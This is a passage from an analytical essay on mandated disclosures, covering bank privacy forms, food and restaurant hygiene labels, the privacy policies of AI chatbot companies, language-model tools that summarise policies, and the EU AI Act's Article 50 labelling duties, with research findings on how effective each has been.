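Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur published the first large survey of the completed forms in 2016. Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016) quotes their main results. Their software searched Google for standard notices from 19,329 financial institutions and found 6,191. It found none for about two thirds of the institutions, not the three quarters that Vice said had skipped the form, and a failed search doesn't show that a bank skipped it. Xian found a federal notice at 97% of the largest banks in 2024 and early 2025, mostly in the standard format.

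About 100 institutions in the 2016 survey stated on the form that they shared data for a purpose that customers have a legal right to limit, and also that customers couldn't limit it. A program can find this contradiction by comparing two boxes in the same row, while finding it in an ordinary privacy policy would take careful reading. But software can't tell whether a consistent form is true. When the researchers contacted 24 institutions with contradictory forms in an earlier study, some replied that the form was wrong and their actual practices were different.

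The standard form has stayed at two pages, and it is still the only privacy notice for just over half of the banks in Xian's study. Other banks have added longer policies alongside it. Among the largest banks, the median combined length of all their policies is about 4,000 words, close to the average length of a policy in Brackin's sample of major companies.

Of the 915 banks with a standard form and at least one other policy, 505 (55%) denied some type of sharing on the form but described related sharing in another policy. Xian attributes this mainly to the law's narrow scope, since the form covers only financial information and a bank's website collects much more. Some of these cases are not real contradictions. The most common involved cookies that measure how people use a website, which is different from giving customers' data to other companies for their own marketing. But few customers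 would know the difference, because the form uses the general term "personal information".

Better information also helps customers only if they can act on it. Xian found 879 banks that shared data with other financial companies for joint marketing. Only 6% of them let customers refuse, because the law doesn't require it. Customers could switch banks instead, but most probably have stronger reasons than privacy for choosing one. Neither survey tested whether the form led banks to share less. An earlier study of the free-form notices, *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation* (Sheng and Cranor, 2006), concluded that large banks and credit card companies complied minimally and still shared customers' data extensively with affiliates.

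### Food labels

The US nutrition panel is also a fixed list, with numbers in standard units, so a shopper can compare two cereals in seconds. A laboratory can check those numbers, and in the inspection model of privacy policies, firms should meet duties that can be checked in this way.

But easy detection deters firms only if someone checks. Shen and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat and poultry labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

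The 48% figure covers two vitamins, whose levels vary between batches and fall in storage, and Shen and colleagues don't report the size of the errors, so it doesn't show that half of all nutrition labels are badly wrong. Injunctions are also a narrow measure of enforcement, since the FDA can send warning letters. Still, with so little testing, the accuracy of most labels depends on the producer's honesty and care. Consumers can't sue over labels under federal law, although some have sued under state laws. Competitors can sue under federal law, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice, but they are likely to do so only when a false claim costs them sales.

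Labels can change what people eat even if few shoppers read them, because a producer may change a recipe to avoid printing a bad number. The best-known example is trans fat, which US labels have had to list since 2006. Many producers removed it around that time, but they also faced pressure from health campaigns and lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much the label contributed.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

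Hygiene grades fit Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions better than the other examples. Customers see the letter at the door, understand it at once and can usually eat somewhere else. Restaurants quickly notice when customers go elsewhere.

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had improved, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% relative to the rest of California. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the leading critics of mandated disclosure, once cited the study as a success for simplification. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators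 cited the fall in hospital admissions in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues dispute that result, but they did not re-examine the other two. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that southern California had had a large salmonella outbreak. In Los Angeles, admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling before the county introduced grades. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading policies, they found almost the same "effect".

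They also found a problem in the statistical model. The original study used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to remove any general change in hospital use. If $F$ is the change in foodborne admissions and $D$ the change in other digestive admissions, both on a logarithmic scale, the effect of grades should be

$$(F_{\text{LA}} - F_{\text{South}}) - (D_{\text{LA}} - D_{\text{South}})$$

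where "South" is the rest of southern California. Foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, or about 17%. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere in the south. The two differences are 0.00 and −0.01, which leaves an effect of about zero. The original model, however, assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Applied to the same data, it replaces −0.19 and 0.09 with a single average of −0.05, and grades then appear to cut foodborne admissions by about 24%.

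Correcting the model doesn't remove the effect in every comparison. With the rest of the state as the control group, the corrected model still shows a fall of about 18% where grades were compulsory. When Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, a common infection the original study left out, the fall shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their result. They report a clear fall relative to central and northern California, but concede that it is insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains could have changed their practices across the region, for instance, but that can't explain a decline that began years before the grades. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, and the case that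 grades prevented illness is now weak.

The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they seem. A restaurant with 90 points gets an A and one with 89 gets a B, so an inspector can spare the owner a B by overlooking one small fault. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems with the grading. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found that grades had become inflated in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. Such problems make a letter grade less informative, even though it is easy to understand.

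The evidence that customers respond is better. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp displayed a warning for the worst. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. San Francisco already had the scores, so the change came from showing them where people choose restaurants.

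### Minimum reading scores for insurance

Florida regulates how hard insurance contracts are to read, rather than their format, by requiring a Flesch Reading Ease score of at least 45. According to Wagner, only 6.7% of privacy policies scored above 45 in 2021, and the median score was 31.8.

An official can check this rule in seconds, which solves the main problem with the GDPR's plain-language duty. But the rule doesn't limit length, and splitting sentences can be enough to meet it. The median privacy policy would need another 13.2 points to reach Florida's threshold. If its sentences average 27 words, as in Wagner's collection, splitting each one in half would add 13.7 points without replacing any difficult words.

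It is unclear whether insurers write to the formula in this way. Researchers could compare contracts from before and after a state adopted a minimum score and test how well readers understand each. If scores rose but understanding didn't, insurers would have improved little besides the score. A minimum score might still be worth having, since it would at least rule out the longest sentences.

### What keeps a disclosure short, and what gets left out

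Firms can't easily lengthen a disclosure when a regulator controls the space. A lawyer can add a caveat to a privacy policy by writing another sentence, but the bank privacy form has almost no room for one. The safe harbour also discourages changes, because a bank takes a legal risk if it replaces the official wording with its own.

The same control makes the form slow to change. The prototype had to be on paper, not on the web, according to the designers' report, published by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2006). Xian found third-party marketing cookies on the websites of 1,252 banks, but only 184 of them mentioned such cookies in any of their policies. The industry's complaint that the form was too simple was partly right, though it may also have been partly self-interested.

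A short form also needs facts that fit into a few comparable boxes. Data sharing fits less well than calories, because one "yes" can cover anything from a single mailing to constant tracking. Comparing forms helps people choose only if firms differ. On the bank form, 93% of banks said they don't share data with outside companies for those companies' own marketing, so that row rarely helps a customer choose between two banks.

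Xian recommends adding online tracking to the table and stating on the form that it currently covers only financial information. Both changes would make the form more accurate, and the first would make it longer. A similar form for websites would need rows for advertising, location data and much else. It would shorten what companies publish only if lawmakers let it replace the full policy. Otherwise companies would probably publish both, as the largest banks do.

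## Privacy policies of AI chatbot companies, and software that reads policies for people

AI chatbot companies process a lot of personal data, so the GDPR and the CCPA already apply to them. Their privacy policies are about as long as those of other well-known companies, and probably a little harder to read.

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI chatbot companies' privacy policies up to August 2025, and 115 supplementary privacy documents. The study covers 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, in five countries. The 74 versions come from nine of these companies, because the researchers left out the general policies of Google and Meta, which cover much more than AI.

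The AI policies averaged 3,346 words per version. Tao and colleagues conclude that this is 53.6% longer than the 2,178-word average for ordinary websites in March 2019. They call the 2019 figure a yardstick rather than a control group, but it is not a good yardstick because it is six years older than the latest AI policies. It also comes from the collection of Amos and colleagues, which includes many little-known sites with short policies. The AI policies are 7% shorter than Wagner's average for mostly popular sites in the same month, which was 3,599 words.

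Newer figures support this. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counted 52,601 words in total in the privacy policies of ten top free Android apps, including TikTok, Temu and ChatGPT.

| Collection | Date | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues, popular and less popular sites | March 2019 | 2,178 |
| Wagner, mostly popular sites | March 2019 | 3,599 |
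| Wagner, mostly popular sites | March 2021 | 4,191 |
| Tao and colleagues, AI companies | 2021 to August 2025 | 3,346 |
| Brackin, major companies | January 2026 | About 4,200 |
| Aryal and colleagues, ten top apps | January 2026 | 5,260 |

These samples differ in many ways, and some are tiny, but they give no reason to think that AI companies write longer policies than other similarly prominent companies.

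The evidence on readability is a little less favourable to the AI companies. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade level of their policies rose from 14.77 in 2023 to 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for ordinary websites in 2019. Part of the rise may come from the addition of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to the collection in late 2023, because the yearly median doesn't separate changes in existing companies' policies from the effect of adding new companies. About 75% of sentences in the 2025 policies contained a vague word such as "might", down from 81% in 2023. Wagner found 72% for popular websites in 2021 with the same word list, so the AI companies' policies are only slightly vaguer.

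### What fills these policies, and what changes them

The privacy policies of AI chatbot companies differ from ordinary ones mainly in what they cover. The companies collect users' chats, uploaded files and ratings of the chatbot's answers. Many also train their models on public web pages, which can contain personal data about people who have never used a chatbot. Some pass users' requests to outside services, such as search engines.

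Rules on training can be complicated. Mistral, for example, trained its models on what users of its free service typed, but not on what paying customers typed. Tao and colleagues counted only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, whose main policies explained that users could opt out of having their data used for training. A company that doesn't train on users' chats has less need to offer an opt-out. Few people seem to opt out. The researchers cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had done so.

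Much of the detail is in documents other than the main privacy policy. At the end of the study period, the 11 companies had 52 supplementary documents. Anthropic had 27 of these, mostly help articles. In February 2025, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum. The main policy can therefore stay the same length while the total text grows, as happened with the banks that published a longer policy alongside a standard form.

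Companies also save space by being less specific. OpenAI renamed its section on California privacy rights "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the CCPA with "local law". The section can now cover many states, but readers have to work out which law applies to them.

Tao and colleagues extracted 3,463 sentence-level edits and compared the dates of new policy versions with 18 events to see what prompts changes. Many updates coincided with product launches. For example, when Mistral launched its products in December 2023, it dropped a statement that it collected no private or customer data and began describing what it did collect. Responses to regulators took longer. The Irish data protection authority went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe to its policy almost three months later.

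The researchers claim only a correlation. OpenAI published a new version of its policy about every two and a half months, so some would fall close to an important event by chance. The content of the edits is better evidence than their timing, because a new section on European rights is an obvious response to a European lawsuit.

The EU AI Act had left almost no trace in these documents by August 2025. Only Mistral referred to it, in a supplementary document.

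### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy provides the clearest example of a regulator changing an AI company's policy. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. One condition was that it publish a notice telling people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, how OpenAI used their data for training. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had published this information, created a form for objecting, and put a link to the policy where people could read it before signing up.

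The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), faults OpenAI for publishing its earlier policy only in English and for putting the link where new users couldn't read it before entering their data. The policy also didn't explain how OpenAI used personal data to train its models.

OpenAI replied that the policy did mention using people's content to improve and develop its services. The Garante answered that people wouldn't understand this familiar phrase to mean training a generative AI model. OpenAI also pointed to a pop-up message, two help articles and years of published research. The Garante held that the required information must appear in the privacy policy itself, and that other documents can only add to it.

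Unclear wording is usually hard to prove, but it was easy to prove here because the wording replaced an explanation that was missing altogether. The decision also gives companies a reason to write longer policies, since putting the explanation outside the policy doesn't meet the duty.

Even a well-written privacy policy wouldn't reach people who never visited OpenAI's site but whose data the company had taken from the web. The Garante had therefore also ordered an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI bought newspaper space and arranged an interview with one of its executives, but the Garante objected that it hadn't agreed to the content beforehand.

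The November 2024 decision fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine against a generative AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The fine covered the poor privacy policy and four other alleged breaches, including the lack of age checks and the failure to report the bug to the Garante.

On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision, including the fine, because the regulator no longer had jurisdiction when it issued it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court held that it should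 have handed the whole case to the Irish authority.

The court didn't consider whether the privacy policy had been adequate. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that this question now falls, at least in principle, to the Irish regulator. The Garante has temporarily removed its decision from its website, and the decision is now a poor guide to what the law requires. The case still shows that a regulator can get a policy changed quickly, since the ban led to a new policy within a month. The fine came 19 months after the ban, and the court overturned it.

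### P3P, an early machine-readable format

The length of privacy policies would matter much less if software could read them for people. Engineers tried this in the early 2000s with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. A website would publish a version of its policy in this format, and a program on the user's computer would compare it with the user's preferences. One such program, Privacy Bird, showed the result in traffic-light colors.

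No law required websites to use P3P, and few did. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Wagner recounts that many P3P policies contained errors, which their owners seldom corrected. P3P also had no mechanism to ensure that the code matched the written policy, or that either matched what the company did.

Language models can produce similar records without the company's help. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, used one to convert 10,000 website policies into structured data. Their system sorts the information a company collects into 237 types, then links each practice, such as sharing or deletion, to the types it affects. This solves P3P's adoption problem and removes the risk that a company publishes two conflicting versions of its policy, although the model can misread the policy. The records don't show whether the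 company follows it.

Tang and colleagues also left out sections for people in particular places, which they plan to study later. This gap is serious because Brackin found that many companies describe some practices in specific terms only there.

### How accurately language models read policies

Aryal and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single prompt for each task and no special training. In one test, the models labelled passages in a standard collection of 115 policies that experts had already labelled. For data that a company collects itself, 81.8% of the models' labels matched the experts' (precision), and the models found 70.9% of what the experts had marked (recall). For data shared with third parties, precision was 91.4% and recall was 70.8%.

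The models missed almost three items in ten, but the researchers found their results comparable to the agreement between human annotators. The models were also much better than some of the specialised software they might replace. An older tool for finding contradictions reported five in the ten app policies, all in Shein's and all false alarms. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested and would probably do better.

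Answering people's own questions is a more realistic test. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) built a browser extension that rates the policy of the site a person is visiting and answers questions about it. An initial assessment took about 20 seconds, while Wagner estimated that reading an average policy takes 17 minutes.

In a study with 22 people, the extension gave 368 answers, in which the researchers found 43 problems caused by the language model. In five cases the model made something up, such as a claim that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation practices. In 12 it left out relevant information, and in another 12 it repeated the company's reassuring language. The count somewhat understates the problems, because the researchers accepted true answers from the model's general knowledge even when it didn't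 tell the user that the information wasn't in the policy.

Freiberger and colleagues then changed the system to look up relevant passages first and give no answer if it didn't find enough support for one. They reran 339 of the questions.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct and faithful to the policy | 185 |
| Answered with some problem | 11 |
| Declined because the answer wasn't in the policy | 45 |
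| Declined because the policy was vague or only implied an answer | 42 |
| Declined because the system had only part of the policy | 13 |
| Declined for other reasons, such as missing the relevant passage | 43 |

None of the answers contained invented information, although one drew a wrong conclusion from the right passage. In exchange, the system declined to answer 42% of the questions. Better software could fix the failures in the last two rows, but not those in the two rows above them, which cover 87 questions, or about a quarter of the total. For those questions, the policy didn't contain a reliable answer. For example, one person asked who a company's "trusted partners" were, but the policy didn't define the term. The first version of the system had made up an answer.

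### Whether people make better choices

People in that study liked the extension and said it made them more aware of privacy, but the study had no comparison group and the researchers didn't measure the extension's effect on decisions outside the lab. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which people made decisions about online services with or without an AI assistant. Those who had it understood the companies' practices better and were less likely to agree to something that conflicted with preferences they had stated earlier. This is encouraging, but people who have just answered questions about their privacy preferences probably pay more attention to privacy than they would when signing up for an app at home.

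Understanding a policy better may not change what people choose. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent received the same policy in one of six designs, some with highlighting, plain-language explanations or a slide summary. They then took a quiz and needed five out of six to pass. The slide summary did best, but only 41.7% of its readers passed on the first attempt, and it wasn't significantly better than plain text.

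In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, even after seeing the correct answers to the questions they got wrong. Many may have thought that a simple learning app was harmless, or that little was at stake in an imaginary decision. Even an assistant that explains a policy perfectly might have little effect on such decisions.

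### Vague policies and company-owned assistants

A language model makes a long policy easier to use, but it can't recover facts that the company left out. If a company writes that it keeps data "as long as necessary", a summary helps the reader only by pointing out that the phrase is vague, not by repeating it or adding a guess about its meaning.

Software can at least find such statements in large numbers. Tang and colleagues' system marks a statement as "underspecified" when it covers some of a company's data but doesn't make clear which. A regulator could use a similar tool to check thousands of policies and ask companies to explain the worst passages. If the inspection model is right, this might improve clarity more than consumers' use of the tools would. However, companies could learn which phrases the software flags and avoid only those.

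Consumers also have to consider who runs the assistant. Tao and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer AI tools that answer questions about their own documents. These can help people find the right page among dozens, but the companies have an interest in how the answers sound. Even the independent extension repeated some of the bias in the policies. When someone asked where their data would go, it ended its answer by saying that TikTok shared data mainly within the company and with "trusted partners to operate and improve the app".

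A summary can influence people through what it emphasises. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw mock search results on a debated issue, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries significantly shifted people's attitudes and what they intended to do. Privacy policies weren't among the topics, but a company's assistant could have a similar effect by describing personalisation at length and data sharing briefly, even if every statement was accurate. Several people who tried the browser extension asked for links to the relevant parts of the policy, which would let users check an answer without reading the whole document.

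## Labels and notices for people who meet AI: Article 50 and similar rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label some of what AI produces. The notice "You are interacting with an AI system" is seven words long, while a typical privacy policy has thousands, and a company gains nothing by making the notice longer. The danger is that people see so many labels that they stop noticing them, which researchers call disclosure fatigue, or that they start to trust whatever has no label.

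### Who has to disclose what

The Act divides transparency duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
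| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | The AI nature is obvious |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the input |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | None apart from law enforcement |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter rule for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
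| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review plus editorial responsibility |

Every duty has an exception for systems that the law permits for fighting crime, but a police chatbot that takes reports from the public still has to identify itself as AI. People who use AI for non-professional purposes are not deployers, and nor are platforms that only host what others have made.

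Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The other duties had no grace period. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need a label, but older AI-generated text does if a company publishes it after that date.

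The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. But they are far more concrete than the guidance companies got on the GDPR's plain-language duty.

### What a chatbot has to tell its users

Providers may choose how to tell people they are dealing with AI, but the Commission considers some methods insufficient. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough on its own, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant", stating that the system "uses LLMs", or posting a general notice that services on the website use AI. In a phone call, a distinctive tone can accompany a spoken statement but can't replace it.

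The exemption for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a customer service chatbot on a public website generally doesn't, because some users may mistake its replies for a person's. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for.

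The guidelines are less clear about how often people have to see the notice. In one paragraph, the Commission writes that a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction with the system will usually suffice. In another, it wants the notice at least once at the start of each session. A cautious lawyer would choose the second reading, under which someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day would see 3,650 notices a year instead of a single notice.

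The Commission asks for notices proportionate to the context, so that people don't start ignoring them, a problem it calls "banner blindness". It reserves periodic reminders for riskier situations, such as AI companions, health or financial advice, and systems used by children. It also wants chatbots to tell people they are AI whenever someone asks. That seems the best-designed part of the guidance, since it gives people a truthful answer when they want one without distracting everyone else.

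Some American laws fix the interval instead. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, and New York sets a similar interval for AI companions generally. A fixed interval is easy to check, but it fits actual use poorly. A teenager who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would never reach three hours in one sitting.

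Notices about emotion recognition can be even simpler. A deployer has to tell people that the system is operating, for example on a sign at the entrance to an exhibition room, but Article 50 doesn't require the deployer to explain why. Where the GDPR applies, the deployer must still state the purpose in a privacy notice. The Article 50 notice is therefore an addition to the privacy notice, though companies may combine the two.

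### Marks for software

The marking duty can't tire anyone, because people don't see the marks. The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts finished in June 2026. For most content, it requires at least two layers of marking: signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself (according to an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, summarised in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, 2026). Free-form text needs a watermark if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The guidelines exclude computer code and very short outputs such as image captions.

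Providers must also offer a way to check content for marks. A journalist could use this to check a suspicious recording, which is more useful than relying on its maker to have labelled it.

This duty is likely to fail in different ways from a privacy policy. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable), and that the field has no common tests yet. Platforms can also lose the marks when they process an upload. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require this of a platform that only hosts content. When a detector finds no mark, the image could be an authentic photograph or the output of a system that didn't mark it.

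### Labels on deepfakes and news

The legal meaning of "deepfake" is broader than the everyday one. It covers realistic objects, places and events as well as people, and under the guidelines the person shown needn't exist, as long as they plausibly could. It includes an AI-generated speech by a politician and an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is, but not an AI video of mice arguing about cheese, because nobody would believe it.

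The rule for text has a large exemption. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, not just a spell-check. The exemption no longer applies if AI rewrites the article after an editor has approved it.

This gives publishers a reason to check their facts, which may help readers more than a label would. It also makes the duty harder to enforce, because an official can see whether an article has a label but not whether anybody checked it. The inspection model predicts that firms will neglect this kind of duty.

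The code offers deployers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully generated content and one for human work that AI has partly modified. Only the letters "AI" are compulsory, so deployers can leave out the words "generated" and "modified". Bird & Bird suggests that the Commission may have made these words optional because calling a work "generated" could weaken its copyright protection. PPC Land reports that in the Commission's user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when a word such as "modified" accompanied it.

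The icon has to be visible and unobstructed when a person first sees the content, and it has to stay on the content when it is downloaded or reshared. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) notes that a note in the footer or a label that appears for only a second doesn't comply, and that using the official icon doesn't prove compliance.

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). The section on marking had 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section on labels had 219, so 56 had signed both. Signing makes it easier for firms to show that they comply. Firms that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission expects them to compare those methods with the code's. This could make the official icon the norm, much as the safe harbour did for the bank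 privacy form.

### Why labels multiply instead of growing

The GDPR required companies to cover a list of topics, and they wrote a paragraph or more on each, whereas Article 50 requires them to disclose one fact. The simplest duty, telling people they are talking to an AI, is easy to enforce because an official can see at once whether the notice is there.

Companies have a reason to add too many labels, because they can be fined for a missing label but Article 50 has no penalty for an unnecessary one. Several of the boundaries also depend on judgement, and Garina lists among them the line between a deepfake and ordinary editing, and the scope of the lighter rule for artistic works. An advertising agency that has retouched a thousand product photos with AI could examine each one, but putting "AI" on all of them would be cheaper and legally safer. Viewers would then learn that the label usually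 means nothing.

Companies also have a reason to label too little, because disclosing AI use can reduce people's trust in them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI for their work. For instance, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, but a firm that thinks detection is unlikely may still choose not to disclose.

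Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the content. Widespread over-labelling would surprise me in news, where the exemption is generous and a label hurts, but it is plausible in advertising and stock images.

### Cookie banners and browser warnings

Cookie banners are the obvious precedent for showing people too many notices. Degeling and colleagues found that 62.1% of popular websites in the EU showed one after the GDPR took effect, 16 percentage points more than in January 2018. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The banner's position on the screen and the choices it offered strongly affected what people did. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if every box started unticked, as the GDPR's principles imply they should.

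It is hard to see choices that depend so much on layout as considered decisions about privacy. Websites also had a motive to exploit this. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found in a small experiment with 40 people that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The Commission has since accepted that the banners are a nuisance, and in November 2025 it proposed letting people set their preferences once, in the browser.

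Unlike cookie banners, AI labels don't require a decision, so they don't interrupt anyone, and a company can't profit from a careless click. They should annoy people less, but they are also easier to overlook.

Neither cookie study measured how attention fades with repetition, but research on browser security warnings comes closer. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 23.2% of malware warnings but 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms caused by harmless configuration mistakes. Firefox users clicked past only 33% of certificate warnings, so design also plays a part. People evidently don't ignore every warning they see often, but they may well ignore the kind that usually turns out not to matter. This is the best argument against requiring AI labels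 for trivial edits, such as retouching a product photo.

### Whether people notice labels, and what they make of them

Labels for paid articles on news sites closely resemble AI labels, since both are a word or two next to content that looks ordinary. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed such an article to 242 people, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. In a smaller eye-tracking study, 90% of participants noticed a label in the middle of the page, but only 40% noticed one at the top. A practitioner's guide quoted by PPC Land recommends putting the AI label for text at the top, in the byline area or before the headline. That placement satisfies the requirement to inform people at first exposure, but readers may be least likely to look there.

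People who notice an AI label tend to believe the content less. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, though the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help. This is a good reason for labels to separate "generated" from "modified" content, a distinction the code leaves optional.

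A label doesn't necessarily protect people from persuasion. In an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. They were told that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed the labels.

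These two results are compatible. Readers have to take a headline on trust, so its source matters, but they can judge an argument for themselves. The Commission hopes that labels will reduce both deception and manipulation. The experiments give some evidence that labels reduce deception, but none that they reduce manipulation.

Longer labels are unlikely to help. The same practitioner's guide cites 2026 research in which detailed disclosures that named the tool and described human oversight earned less trust from readers than brief ones. Trust isn't the same as understanding, but the finding gives companies another reason to keep labels short.

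### What people infer from a missing label

If only some AI content has labels, people may conclude that unlabeled content is authentic. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with fact-check warnings and called it *The Implied Truth Effect*. Without any warnings, participants would have considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for headlines with a warning but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without one.

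These numbers allow a rough calculation of how complete labelling has to be. If a share $q$ of false headlines has a warning, sharing falls overall only if

$$13.7\,q > 6.4\,(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.32$$

If both effects stay the same size at any level of coverage, warnings on fewer than about a third of the false headlines would do more harm than good. That assumption is doubtful, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to read anything into its absence. "False" is also a stronger warning than "AI". The calculation still shows why gaps in coverage matter.

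Article 50 leaves many gaps by design. A video without a label may be authentic, but it may also be an AI-generated video made by a private individual, made before August 2026, or made by a fraudster who ignores the law. An unlabelled article may have been written by AI and checked by a person. Two days before the duty began, Rudl (2026) reported in *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*, published on the German site netzpolitik.org, that many people welcomed the labelling duty but that the approach had gaps. The headline called the transparency deceptive.

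In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified. The equivalent for AI would be a mark of authenticity on genuine photographs and recordings. That would make a missing label less misleading, but people would have to get used to two kinds of label.

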